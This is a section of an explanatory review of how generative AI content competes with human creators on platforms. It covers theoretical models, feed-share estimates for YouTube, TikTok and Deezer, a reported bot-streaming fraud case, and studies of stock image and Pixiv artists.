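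Yao and colleagues prove that when creators' costs differ, and under a condition on b and d, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs use AI. If the number of creators grows much faster than traffic, the share using AI approaches 100%. In the paper's simulations, the few who still work by hand produce and earn more on average as AI improves, because few human rivals remain.

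This version may also have no pure equilibrium when creators work on several topics. In the paper's example, creator A adopts AI, and creator B responds to the stronger competition by working less. That leaves the AI with less material to draw on, so A goes back to working by hand. B then adopts AI, and the cycle repeats.

The topics people choose can change too. Yao and colleagues simulated the exclusive version with five topics, where the most popular had 20 times the traffic of the least popular. Human creators at first concentrated on the popular topics, but moved towards the niche ones once b passed a certain level. AI is strongest where humans have already produced the most, so creators face less competition from it on obscure topics.

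### Why the contest predicts coexistence

Human creators survive in Yao and colleagues' model mainly because the AI depends on them. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) makes similar assumptions in a model of how platforms buy content, where AI supplements human work at negligible cost. The assumption that AI needs human material to learn from is reasonable, but Yao and colleagues make the AI's output depend on how much humans are producing now. If humans stopped, the AI's output would stop immediately, whereas a real video generator trained last year would keep working.

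The AI in the contest also makes no decisions. It publishes a × s^b whatever happens, and Yao and colleagues leave the incentives of its owner to future research. Suppose one company owned the AI and could choose a. If traffic stayed fixed, as in the examples above, the company would push a as high as possible. But if traffic grew with the square root of human work, discouraging the humans would also drive away the audience. With b = 1 and the same cost per unit of work, the company's own traffic would be proportional to

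a / (1 + a)²

which is highest at a = 1. At a = 9 the company would have 90% of the traffic, but 64% less of it than at a = 1, because the total would have shrunk so much. It would therefore do better to hold its AI back.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar incentive in a model of an online marketplace, such as a stock photo site, that trains AI on its sellers' work. The marketplace sets one price for human work and another for AI work. Creators who leave take their training data with them.

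Suppose the site has two creators, with quality 0.5 and 0.8. Each keeps half of their sales revenue, and the weaker one needs 0.02 to cover costs. The paper's formulas give the following split of customers when the site doesn't pay for training data.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| Buy from the weaker creator | 17.5% | 10% |
| Buy from the stronger creator | 47.5% | 40% |
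| Buy AI content | – | 50% |
| Buy nothing | 35% | 0% |

The weaker creator now barely breaks even. If the site raised the price of human work further, more customers would move to AI, but this creator would leave and the AI would get worse. As AI improves, the site raises the price of AI content and keeps human sales unchanged. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, better AI keeps reducing human work.

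This protection exists only because the AI's owner bears the loss when a creator leaves. A company that trains on material from thousands of websites would bear very little of that loss, and its rivals would share the benefit if it held back. An individual AI user on TikTok has even less reason to hold back.

### When AI serves some tastes better than others

AI can also crowd some niches and neglect others. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, studies this with a model built to test a payment scheme for creators. Each creator can make one item by hand, publish one AI item or leave. A handmade item suits the creator's own niche but has a cost. An AI item is free but falls in a random niche, with some niches more likely than others. Even without the payments, nobody leaves, because an AI item always earns something.

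The number of likes in a niche is

consumers^m × items^(1−m)

so adding items to a crowded niche brings fewer and fewer extra likes. If the matching exponent m is one half, each item earns √(consumers/items) times a base amount, which is the creator's share of revenue when supply matches demand.

The niches are variations on a single topic, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Suppose half the audience wants Shiba Inus and half wants greyhounds, but 80% of the AI's pictures show Shibas. If every creator uses AI, a Shiba picture earns √(0.5/0.8) = 0.79 times the base amount and a greyhound picture earns √(0.5/0.2) = 1.58 times. The average AI picture earns 0.95 times the base amount, and the platform still makes about 95% of its maximum revenue despite the lopsided supply.

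An artist who makes greyhound pictures by hand can expect to earn 1.58 times the base amount, minus the cost of the work, compared with 0.95 times that amount using AI. Working by hand therefore earns more if it costs less than 0.63 times the base amount. As more artists work by hand, greyhound pictures become less scarce, until the advantage is gone.

| Cost of working by hand (base amount = 1) | Creators who work by hand | Greyhound share of pictures | Platform revenue, as share of maximum |
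|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 or more | 0% | 20% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 28% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 38% | 99% |

Chaimanowong proves two general results that this example illustrates. The first is that in equilibrium, some creators strictly prefer AI and none strictly prefer to work by hand. Suppose every greyhound artist strictly preferred to work by hand. There would then be at least one greyhound picture for every person who wanted one, and at most one Shiba picture for every person who wanted that. Shiba pictures would earn at least as much as greyhound pictures, and so would a random AI picture. Since the AI picture costs nothing to make, the artists would be better off using AI, which contradicts the assumption. Some artists can still work by hand in equilibrium, as some greyhound artists in the table do, because they earn exactly what they would with AI.

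The second result is that content can't match demand in equilibrium unless the AI's output already does. If supply matched demand, every picture would earn the same amount. Nobody would then pay to make one by hand, so everyone would use AI and 80% of the pictures would show Shibas again.

Creators as a group gain from AI in this model. If working by hand costs 0.4, each creator made a profit of 0.6 before AI and makes about 0.93 with it. But the profit of a Shiba artist who refuses to use AI falls to 0.43, because other people's AI pictures crowd the niche.

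The weakest assumption is that creators can't steer the AI. They could type "greyhound" into the prompt, or generate pictures until one shows a greyhound, which would take five attempts on average. If this took no effort, AI users would fill the gap themselves. Supply would match demand, the platform would earn as much as it could, and nobody would make pictures by hand. Chaimanowong replies that niches can be much finer than breeds, and that at some point customising a picture takes real effort. That is true of details few people would think to ask for. But producers who publish hundreds of variants and copy the most successful ones can find many gaps without knowing where to look.

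The distortion can also build up if the AI trains on its own output. Chaimanowong simulated ten periods in which each new model learned from the platform's content from the previous period. Consumers' tastes clustered around −2 and +2 on a scale, and the first model reproduced this fairly well. By the tenth period, without payments, most content lay near 0, where hardly anyone wanted it, and the platform's revenue was about 78% of its maximum. Yao and colleagues exclude this effect by assuming that AI learns only from human work.

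### The missing middle

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, focus on quality rather than taste. In their model, human creators can reach any quality that their skill allows, at a cost that rises with the square of that quality. AI is cheap but can't exceed a fixed quality ceiling. They predict that the least skilled creators leave, a middle group uses AI, and the most skilled work by hand, with nobody making content just above the AI's ceiling.

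In a simplified version, AI content is free and has a quality of 3 out of 10, while human work sells at cost. A customer who might have bought work of quality 4 would have to pay its full cost to gain one point over something free. If cost rises with the square of quality, only customers who want a quality of at least 6, twice the AI's level, buy human work. Human work between 3 and 6 disappears. If the AI's quality rose to 5, human work would need a quality of 10 to sell.

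Zhang and Zhang found a much smaller loss for human creators in their numerical example of the market before and after AI. The share of consumers who bought human work fell from 14.4% to 12.8%, while another 35.4% bought AI content. Most AI customers had bought nothing before. The price of human work fell from 2.32 to 2.00, and AI content sold for 1.10. They also report that the average price fell by 72.3%, but this can't be right, since even the AI price is only 53% below the original price.

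The losses were far greater in a simulation of 50 human creators who learned by trial and error. Nearly all of them disappeared between the 40th and 60th periods, and about 18% of the original number were active at the end. Zhang and Zhang searched for settings in which some humans, but not all, would survive, so the result isn't a forecast. The survivors had moved from technical to creative skills, as expected in a simulation that assumed AI would improve several times faster at technical work.

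Generated content also makes everything harder to find in this model. Every consumer, including those who buy human work, bears a search cost of

β × ln(1 + η × AI volume)

where β measures how much the clutter bothers people and η scales the volume. When β is low, the total benefit to consumers and producers keeps rising as AI spreads. When β is high, it rises at first and then falls. Zhang and Zhang chose their main value of β to produce this reversal, so they show that it can happen rather than that it will. A good recommender would reduce the search cost, and a platform where people mostly see accounts they already follow might hardly have one.

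### Holding AI off, topic by topic

*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) models the contest between human creators and AI over repeated rounds. In each round, a single player representing all human creators either publishes one item or pauses, while the AI always publishes one. A user then picks one of the items, usually the better one. Because the AI trains on human content, each human item on a topic narrows the AI's quality gap on that topic.

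Suppose that after N human items the gap is 1/√(N + 1), and the chance that the user picks the human item is

1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The first human-made item wins 73% of the time. If making an item costs 55% of a user's value, that first item earns an average profit of 18% of a user's value. After 24 items, the chance of winning falls to just under 55%. Another item would lose money, so the humans leave the topic for good.

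For timeless topics such as history or mathematics, Esmaeili and colleagues conclude that this exit is certain and humans can only delay it. They can delay it longest by publishing, where possible, on topics where another human item won't raise the AI's maximum quality. In one simulation with four topics, humans could publish profitably for at most 561 rounds. The simple rule of always choosing the topic that helped the AI least earned almost exactly as much as the best possible plan.

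The certainty comes from assuming that every topic has a point at which human work no longer covers its cost. The AI never becomes better than the humans in this model, so under the formula above, the human item always has at least an even chance. If that item cost less than 0.5 to make, the humans would never have to leave. All the costs in the simulations of timeless topics are between 0.52 and 0.56. On the other hand, an AI that could overtake human quality would drive out some creators who stay in this model.

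On topics where information goes stale, such as news or pop music, humans can keep competing indefinitely. If a human item becomes half as useful to the AI each round, the AI never has more than the equivalent of one item to learn from. In the example, the human item would keep winning at least 67% of the time. If the item lost only 3% of its usefulness each round, continuous publishing would eventually become unprofitable, but humans could stop for a while and let the AI's knowledge go out of date. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that alternating equal periods of work and rest can earn close to half of the best possible total, which is computationally hard to find.

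Pausing would be hard to organise. In the model, all humans act as a single team, but a real journalist who stopped writing for a month would lose readers to other journalists, whose articles would keep the AI up to date.

### Where the predictions differ

| Model | Who stops working by hand | Variety | Users | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, AI as a separate competitor | Nobody, but everyone does less | Humans move to niche topics | Not studied | AI output depends on current human work |
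| Yao and colleagues, AI open to everyone | High-cost creators first, and nearly everyone in a crowded market | Not studied | Not studied | AI is free, but worthless without some human work |
| Chaimanowong | Creators in niches that AI serves well | Too much of what AI makes most often | Less engagement | Creators can't steer the AI |
| Zhang and Zhang | The least skilled leave and the middle group switches to AI | Work just above AI quality disappears | Cheaper content, but more clutter | AI has a fixed quality ceiling |
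| Esmaeili and colleagues | Everyone on timeless topics, eventually | Human work survives on fast-changing topics | Left open | AI remembers timeless material, and human work is costly |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether people keep making content once AI competes with them. In Yao and colleagues' contest model, people and AI coexist, while the other model predicts that people are certain to stop covering timeless topics. Both models assume that AI learns only from human work, but they differ on whether it forgets what it learned. The second model is surely closer to the truth for a topic like removing rust from a knife, since the method will be the same next year and thousands of people have already explained it. Yao and colleagues' model is a better fit for a review of a knife that came out this morning, because the AI needs somebody to test the knife first.

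The three models' predictions about who keeps working are more similar than they look. Yao and colleagues' model favours creators with low costs and Zhang and Zhang's favours those with high skill, but these may often be the same people. Chaimanowong's model gives every creator the same cost and leaves out quality, so only a creator's niche can determine who keeps working. A skilled creator in a neglected niche would do well in all three models, at least until AI users learned to fill that niche.

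Content is free or nearly free to make in all of these models, but none lets a single producer choose to publish a thousand variants. Chaimanowong's creators make one item each, and Esmaeili and colleagues' AI publishes one per round. If every creator in the dog example published ten AI pictures instead of one, a handmade greyhound picture would earn 0.5 times the base amount instead of 1.58. Ten AI pictures would earn 3.0 times the base amount in total, so nobody would return to working by hand, however little it cost. The formula exaggerates these earnings because it lets total likes triple while people have no more time to look at pictures. With a fixed amount of attention, the handmade greyhound would earn even less, unless the recommender could identify it as deserving more than one picture's share.

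## How much generated content recommenders show people

Platforms record every impression, but no large one seems to publish the share that goes to generated content, so outsiders estimate it by opening new accounts, following known producers or counting uploads. In October 2025, about a fifth of the first 500 short videos on one new YouTube account were AI-generated. On a new TikTok account in May 2026, the figure was 59%. On the music service Deezer, AI tracks now make up more than half of uploads on peak days but only 1% to 3% of plays.

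Early research looked at still images. In 2024, Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory and Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One post with an AI-generated image got 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook also recommended AI images to people who didn't follow the pages that posted them. DiResta and Goldstein chose the pages because they posted AI images, so their study doesn't measure what share of anyone's feed was AI-generated.

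### Two new accounts

The YouTube figure comes from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* describes Kapwing as a video-editing company that also makes AI-powered tools. Striking numbers about AI video bring the company publicity. Its staff opened a new account and counted 104 AI-generated videos (21%) and 165 "brainrot" videos (33%) among the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short videos. "Brainrot" means compulsive, nonsensical and low-quality videos, which are often AI-generated too.

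The 165 brainrot videos almost certainly include the 104 AI-generated ones, which would mean that 61 of the brainrot videos were not AI-generated. Kapwing's YouTube report doesn't state the overlap, but its summary gives a range of 21% to 33% for slop or brainrot, and Kapwing's later report on TikTok calls the 104 videos "AI brainrot". Ammon News' *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*, a reprint of a Guardian article, also describes brainrot as a category that includes AI slop. Some outlets instead added the two figures together. PPC Land's *One third of YouTube Shorts feed now consists of AI-generated slop* described the 104 as additional to the 165, which would bring the total to 54%.

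The first 16 videos contained neither kind. If each video had an independent 21% chance of being AI-generated, a run of 16 without one would happen only about 2% of the time. YouTube may start new users on safer material, or the recommender may have reacted to how the tester watched, though Kapwing doesn't say how long the tester stayed on each video. It could also be luck, since people notice odd patterns after the fact.

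Kapwing repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026 for *The TikTok AI Slop Report* and classed 294 of 500 videos as AI slop. One heading in the report wrongly gives the figure as one in three. The first video was AI-generated. Kapwing concludes that a new TikTok user gets nearly three times as much slop as a new YouTube user, but the tests were seven months apart and may have used different definitions. Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality content distributed to farm views or sway political opinion, but the TikTok count included any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, however carefully made, plus shoddy compilations with AI scripts and voiceovers.

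Kapwing's 500-video tests also cover only about the first day and a half of normal use. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, used viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users, who watched an average of 332 videos a day. The platform has almost no information about a user this early, so TikTok shows popular videos meant for a broad audience. Someone who has watched knife restorations for three years might see far fewer generated videos, or far more if generated knife restorations are popular.

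The 500 videos are not a random sample, because the recommender chooses each video partly based on what happened with the earlier ones. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points, therefore doesn't apply. In effect, each test samples only one account, and nobody knows whether a second account would have had a share of 10% or 35%.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a better method. It ran automated accounts through 100 American residential internet connections so that each looked like a separate person, and TikTok banned only one account. No audit of this kind appears to have counted AI-generated videos. One that did could measure how much their share varies between accounts and test whether lingering on one makes the recommender show more of them.

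Donated histories like those in *SILC* would be better still, because they record what real people saw over months. But videos disappear, and the researchers could retrieve details for only 2.65 million of the 3.9 million different videos in the 100 histories. If generated videos disappear more often than others, a count of them made months later would be too low.

### Leading channels and what they earn

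Kapwing also looked at 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels, the top 100 in every country. According to the Guardian article *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025), 278 of them published only AI slop. Together, these channels had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated revenue of $117 million a year.

That is 1.9% of the channels, a much lower share than in the new user's feed. The two figures needn't conflict, because a list of leading channels favours those that have had years to build an audience and leaves out channels that mix AI videos with other material. Nearly one in ten of YouTube's fastest-growing channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated content, according to a Guardian analysis that Kapwing cites.

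The revenue estimate is weak. Kapwing took it from Social Blade, a site that tracks channel statistics and multiplies views by an average rate. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, had 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million a year. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel in which cute pets defeat wild animals, had 2.02 billion views and an estimated $4.04 million. Both estimates come to about $2 per thousand views, although advertisers pay very different prices to reach Indians and South Koreans. YouTube may not be paying some of these channels at all.

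### TikTok accounts that post generated videos

In *Agentic AI Accounts*, the most detailed study of the producers themselves, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) looked for TikTok accounts that use generative AI to post in bulk and test what spreads. The researchers mostly work for AI Forensics, a research group that receives foundation money and urges platforms to enforce their rules on AI content.

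To find these accounts, the researchers trained the feed of a new TikTok account. In three two-hour sessions in July and August 2025, they watched to the end any post that looked AI-generated and swiped away from others within five seconds. TikTok soon served more of whatever they had watched. This made the accounts easy to find, but it means the sample can't be used to estimate how common they are. The test account was in Italy, so more than a fifth of the accounts they found were Italian.

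The researchers then monitored 354 accounts from 13 August to 13 September. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), a summary of the study, describes this month of monitoring and then reports over 43,000 posts with 4.5 billion views. Most of those views must have come from earlier months. The accounts uploaded only 9,898 of the posts during the monitored month. The ten most-viewed accounts gained 346 million views in that time, and the tenth gained 14 million. For the month's total to reach 4.5 billion, the other 344 accounts would have needed an average of 12 million each, almost as much as the tenth account.

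The study includes figures for failures, which are missing from the sales pitches of companies like Doublespeed. The table shows five of the ten accounts that posted most during the month.

| Type of content | Posts in the month | Average views per post | Posts with over 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citizen journalism | 374 | 23,411 | 99 |
| Social situations | 186 | 2,442 | 6 |
| Satire of authority figures | 167 | 915 | 3 |
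| Miscellaneous AI slop | 144 | 70,474 | 38 |
| Satire of authority figures | 104 | 774 | 1 |

None of the ten accounts that posted most was among the ten most viewed. Across active accounts, the correlation between number of posts and views was 0.20, so posting volume explains only about 4% of the variation in views. One account gained 19 million views in the month although none of its new posts passed 10,000, presumably because old hits kept circulating. Posting in bulk works for some accounts, but many people make a hundred videos a month that almost nobody watches.

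Most of these accounts probably earn little directly from TikTok. Stanusch and colleagues found that 129 accounts had enough followers for TikTok's payment programme, but only 13% of those accounts' posts met its other requirements. This is another reason to distrust revenue estimates that multiply views by a payment rate.

### Counting how much producers make

TikTok reported that it had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but it did not say what share of all videos, or of viewing, these made up. In Stanusch and colleagues' sample, 55% of AI posts had no disclosure, and only about 32% had one of TikTok's official labels, nearly always because the creator had added it. If the same share of generated videos had official labels across TikTok, 1.3 billion labelled videos would mean about 4 billion generated ones. The sampled accounts are hardly typical, so the calculation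 mainly shows how far a count of labels could understate the number of generated videos.

In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimated how many videos people generate worldwide, to calculate the energy this uses. Before OpenAI closed its video app Sora, they recorded 3.3 million public videos on the app's feed over 54 days. They also monitored a public counter on HeyGen's site and added figures that six other providers had published. The estimated total for 2026 was 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos, including 3.8 billion from the generator Grok Imagine.

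Many of those videos never reach a feed. A producer who generates twenty openings and posts one adds twenty to the total. The total can also understate how much generated video people see, because Coignion and colleagues exclude videos of talking AI avatars and any AI editing of real footage, and a producer can upload the same clip to fifteen accounts. The total shows that supply is enormous, but we can't use it to estimate what share of feeds is generated.

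### Many uploads and few listeners

Music is the only area where a single company publishes the AI-generated share of both uploads and listening. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), written for Deezer, reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks passed half of daily uploads for the first time in July 2026, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). But they account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of these tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

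If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, AI music played by real people makes up 0.3% of all streams. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a reason to make AI uploads sound like a serious problem, but less reason to understate how much people listen to them.

Comparing half of uploads with 0.3% of real listening is still misleading, partly because uploads are new by definition, while people listen to music from the past seventy years. Suppose tracks uploaded in the last year get 10% of all streams. If half of those tracks were AI-generated and people liked them as much as the others, they would get 5% of streams, so the right benchmark would be 5% rather than 50%.

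The second is that Deezer removes AI tracks from its automated recommendations and its editors' playlists. Listeners have to search for them, follow a link or add them from elsewhere, so the low share shows only how AI music does when the service doesn't recommend it.

People who switch to Deezer provide some evidence about other services. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Listeners evidently fail to notice some AI music, but the 57% figure is weak evidence of how much of it they hear. If everyone had 500 saved tracks and each track had the same 0.17% chance (about one in 600) of being AI-generated, about 57% of people would have at least one.

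### Fake listeners

When real listeners don't play a track, its producers can play it with bots, which are automated accounts that stream music all day. These plays earn royalties, and unless the service filters them out, they can also get the track recommended by a system that counts plays, as coordinated accounts did in Li and colleagues' simulation.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran the best-documented scheme of this kind from 2017 to 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, he bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from an accomplice, uploaded them to services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and used bots to stream them billions of times. In a 2017 calculation quoted in Lewis Silkin's *AI hits a sour note in US streaming fraud lawsuit* (2024), Smith estimated that he could generate 661,440 streams a day and earn $1,207,128 a year, or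 half a cent per stream.

The operation then grew to about four times the daily streams planned in 2017. Its bots generated 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). The indictment mentions over a thousand bot accounts running at once, while Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026) gives up to 10,000. The higher number fits that month better, because a thousand accounts would each have had to play a song every 32 seconds, day and night, while 10,000 would each have had to play about 270 songs a day.

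Generative AI helped Smith by supplying songs to spread the streams across. Eighty million plays a month of one unknown song would have attracted attention immediately. Across 200,000 songs, that is about 13 plays per song per day, which looks like the streaming of an obscure musician's few loyal fans. The songs didn't have to be good or reach anyone, because the bots picked them without a recommender.

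Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, as the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) announced. Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. Smith also agreed to return $8 million, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). Every payment to him came out of the shared royalty pool, which left less for everybody else, though his lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on other artists.

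Bots create problems for musicians and also make real audiences harder to measure, because public view and play counts include any fake activity the platform has missed. This presumably applies to the billions of views that Kapwing and AI Forensics report.

### Separating supply from amplification

A feed can fill up with generated videos just because producers upload so many. Or the ranking software may favour such videos before anyone has responded to them, as some retrieval models favour machine-written text. Another possibility is that the first viewers respond to them more strongly than to other videos, perhaps because they enjoy them, want to argue about them or are bots, and the recommender then shows the videos more widely. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by counting the videos in a feed, and Kapwing acknowledges that only Google knows whether YouTube's algorithm or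 the number of uploads produced its result.

One test for amplification is to divide the generated share of impressions by the generated share of uploads. A result of 1 means that generated items get impressions in proportion to their numbers, and a result above 1 suggests amplification. The items compared have to be the same age and on the same topic. The invented platform below has equal numbers of uploads on two topics and treats generated and human-made videos identically within each topic.

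| Topic | Generated share of uploads | Topic's share of the feed | Generated share of impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's videos | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Fitness | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Both together | 31% | 100% | 48% |

The recommender favours children's videos, and because most of those are generated, the overall ratio is about 1.6, which could be mistaken for strong amplification of generated content. A feed that favours recent uploads can mislead in the same way, because generated videos tend to be newer.

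Kapwing's TikTok report comes closest to such a comparison. Besides the new account's feed, staff checked 10,742 videos on the pages for popular hashtags in 20 categories. The slop share was 57.4% for children's videos, about 35% for science and education, and under 2% for fitness, music and fashion. The share in the new account's feed was 59%, higher than in any category, so no mixture of these topics would produce it. This is some evidence that the feed favoured generated videos. But TikTok also chooses which videos to feature on a hashtag page, so the videos there are not a random sample of uploads, and they may be older than those in the feed.

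Even a ratio adjusted for age and topic does not show whether the recommendation software or the viewers caused the difference. Separating the two effects requires data from the first small audience on which each new video is tested. In each column of this invented example, AI-generated content ends up making up 45% of the feed.

| Generated share of | Producers upload more | Software favours generated videos from the start | Early viewers respond more |
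|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Trial impressions | 45% | 45% | 30% |
| Impressions after a week | 45% | 45% | 45% |

A platform could also remove bot activity from its trial figures, then compare generated and human-made videos that did equally well in their trials. If the generated videos still got more impressions afterwards, the software would be promoting them for some reason other than how viewers responded in the trials.

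*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an earlier AI Forensics study, suggests that viewers do respond differently to AI content. It examined the top 30 TikTok search results for various hashtags in several countries and found that users shared posts with AI imagery about 1.15 times as often as other posts. However, TikTok had already selected all of these posts for the top 30, so the difference may not hold among ordinary uploads. Sharing a video also doesn't always mean liking it, since many people share strange videos to laugh at them.

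Outsiders could attempt a rougher version of the full comparison by drawing a random sample of videos uploaded in one week on one topic, deciding which are AI-generated, and recording public view counts a day and a month later. View counts differ from impressions because they include visits from searches and links and may leave out people who swiped past. Researchers would also need more than labels to identify the generated videos. But this method would measure supply and audience for the same videos, which none of the studies so far has done.

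An experiment would be more convincing, and Deezer is unusually well placed to run one because it already detects AI tracks and keeps them out of recommendations. It could allow them back in for a random 1% of users, filter out bots, and compare how much AI music those users and everyone else played. The difference would show how much a recommender adds.

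## What happens to human creators and to quality

When art and photo sites allowed AI-generated images, human artists posted roughly 10% to 20% less than they otherwise would have. On Amazon, authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have kept up their output, though human-written novels seem to earn less than they did. This evidence comes from three image platforms and Amazon's bookstore, none of which works like TikTok's main feed.

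### Four meanings of "displacement"

People who say that AI is displacing human work may be talking about any of four things: the average quality of everything producers publish, the quality of what people consume, variety (how much the available items differ from one another), or human output (how much people make without AI). The first two can be quite different because most published work finds almost no audience.

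Suppose a site has 100 handmade pictures with an average quality of 6 out of 10, and visitors look only at the best 20. AI producers then add 900 pictures with an average quality of 3, which lowers the site's average to 3.3. If none of the new pictures reaches the top 20, visitors see the same pictures as before. If ten of them do, visitors see better pictures, but the photographers who lost their places may stop uploading. Variety rises if the new pictures show new subjects, but hardly changes if they are nearly identical.

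Income is a separate matter again, since a photographer can upload as much as ever and sell less.

### Stock images

The study with the best comparison group is *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025). It examines a large stock image site where businesses, bloggers and journalists subscribe to use a set number of pictures, all at the same price. In December 2022 the site announced that sellers could offer AI-generated images if they labelled them, starting six months later. For legal reasons, it kept AI out of "editorial" images, which include those showing real brands. A search for tennis balls could therefore return AI images, while a search for Starbucks mostly could not.

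Goldberg and Lam treated 1,841 search keywords as separate markets, 395 of them for brands, and compared changes in the brand markets with changes in the others, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly uploads of human-made images fell from 40 to 30 in the markets open to AI, and from 40 to 36 in the barred ones. Judging by the barred markets, uploads in the open ones would have fallen to 36 without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is the further fall from 36 to 30, or about 17%.

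The actual estimates come from the equation

log(images + 1) = market effect + month effect + β × (market open to AI, after the policy)

A coefficient of β corresponds to a change of about e^β − 1, so the coefficient of 0.786 for new images means a rise of 119%. The paper's introduction gives 78%, apparently by reading the coefficient as a percentage. Its 39% rise in sales should be about 48% for the same reason. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives new estimates from a revised version of the study.

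| Effect in markets open to AI | May 2025 version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Sellers of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| Human-made images sold | −32% | −28% |

In both versions, the market grew and human-made work declined. The 22% drop in sellers counts everyone who stopped uploading human-made images, including photographers who switched entirely to AI, even if their business grew.

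The versions differ on how the remaining human sellers did. Dividing the change in sales by the change in sellers gives a drop of about 12% in images sold per seller in the 2025 version and almost no change in the 2026 version. Even no change is a little disappointing for these sellers, because Goldberg and Lam believe that mainly weaker artists left, which should have raised the average.

Buyers treated AI images as substitutes for human-made ones. In the 2025 version, the share of new human-made images that sold fell by 5.6 percentage points, even though artists were uploading fewer of them. Before the policy, about 24% of new images in these markets sold.

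Competition from AI images on the site can't explain all of the withdrawal, because much of it happened when very few of them were on offer. In the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, the number of people selling human-made images fell by 16%, and sales fell by 11%. Some artists may have left in protest or because they expected to lose out. Buyers may also have started making their own pictures with tools such as Midjourney, which would hurt sales of tennis ball pictures more than sales of Starbucks shopfront pictures regardless of the site's policy. Goldberg and Lam think this unlikely, since customers pay the site largely for images that are legally safe to use.

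Artists who moved from open markets to barred ones would also distort the comparison, by lowering uploads in the open markets and raising them in the barred ones. Goldberg and Lam got broadly similar results when they chose the comparison markets in other ways.

#### Quality, variety and niches

To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before the policy to predict which ones would sell. A high score therefore means an image resembles what people used to buy. The average score of new images rose by 0.45 points from 49.4, or 0.9%, although the introduction gives about 2%. The scores of images that people bought rose by a similar amount. Scores for new human-made images also rose slightly, which fits the idea that weaker artists left, as some of the theoretical models predict. The 2026 version uses new measures and reports a much larger rise of 10% overall and 2% for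 human-made images. Quality evidently didn't collapse, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure.

The evidence on variety is also mixed. The 2025 introduction reports that variety rose by 28% to 35%, depending on the measure. But in the main results, the spread of new images around each market's earlier average rose by only about 6%, and the spread of human-made images fell by about 4%. The 2026 version finds that AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which Goldberg says may limit their value. Human artists responded by moving into niches.

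This last finding is hard to reconcile with the 2025 introduction's claim that production in niche markets shifted almost completely to AI, and the detailed results don't support that claim. Small markets look more like a refuge for human artists, since uploads of human-made images fell by about 13% in the smaller half of markets, compared with 25% in the larger half. AI images did enter small markets faster, with total uploads up 163% compared with 85% in large ones, but human-made images still made up 64% of new images after the policy.

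Human-made output also fell less in markets dominated by pictures of people, by about 17% compared with 23% in other markets. The site requires a signed release for any recognisable person, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that photographers can supply this more easily than AI users.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a site for anime and manga art with more than 100 million registered users. Looking at the pictures is free, and artists turn attention into income by selling subscriptions, commissions or books. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) focuses on the launch of NovelAI's image generator on 3 October 2022, the first generator to do this style very well.

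The generator was good at single pictures but could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. By November 2022, AI made about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv and only 4% of new comics. Kim and colleagues therefore compared about 675,000 established illustrators with 60,000 established comic artists.

Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', or by 11.3% counting only work made without AI. Fewer than 0.5% of these illustrators switched to posting mostly AI images after the launch. Newcomers posted nearly all the AI images, averaging 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

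| Established illustrators | Change in uploads relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Those who mostly link to paid work | −14.3% |
| Others | −9.4% |
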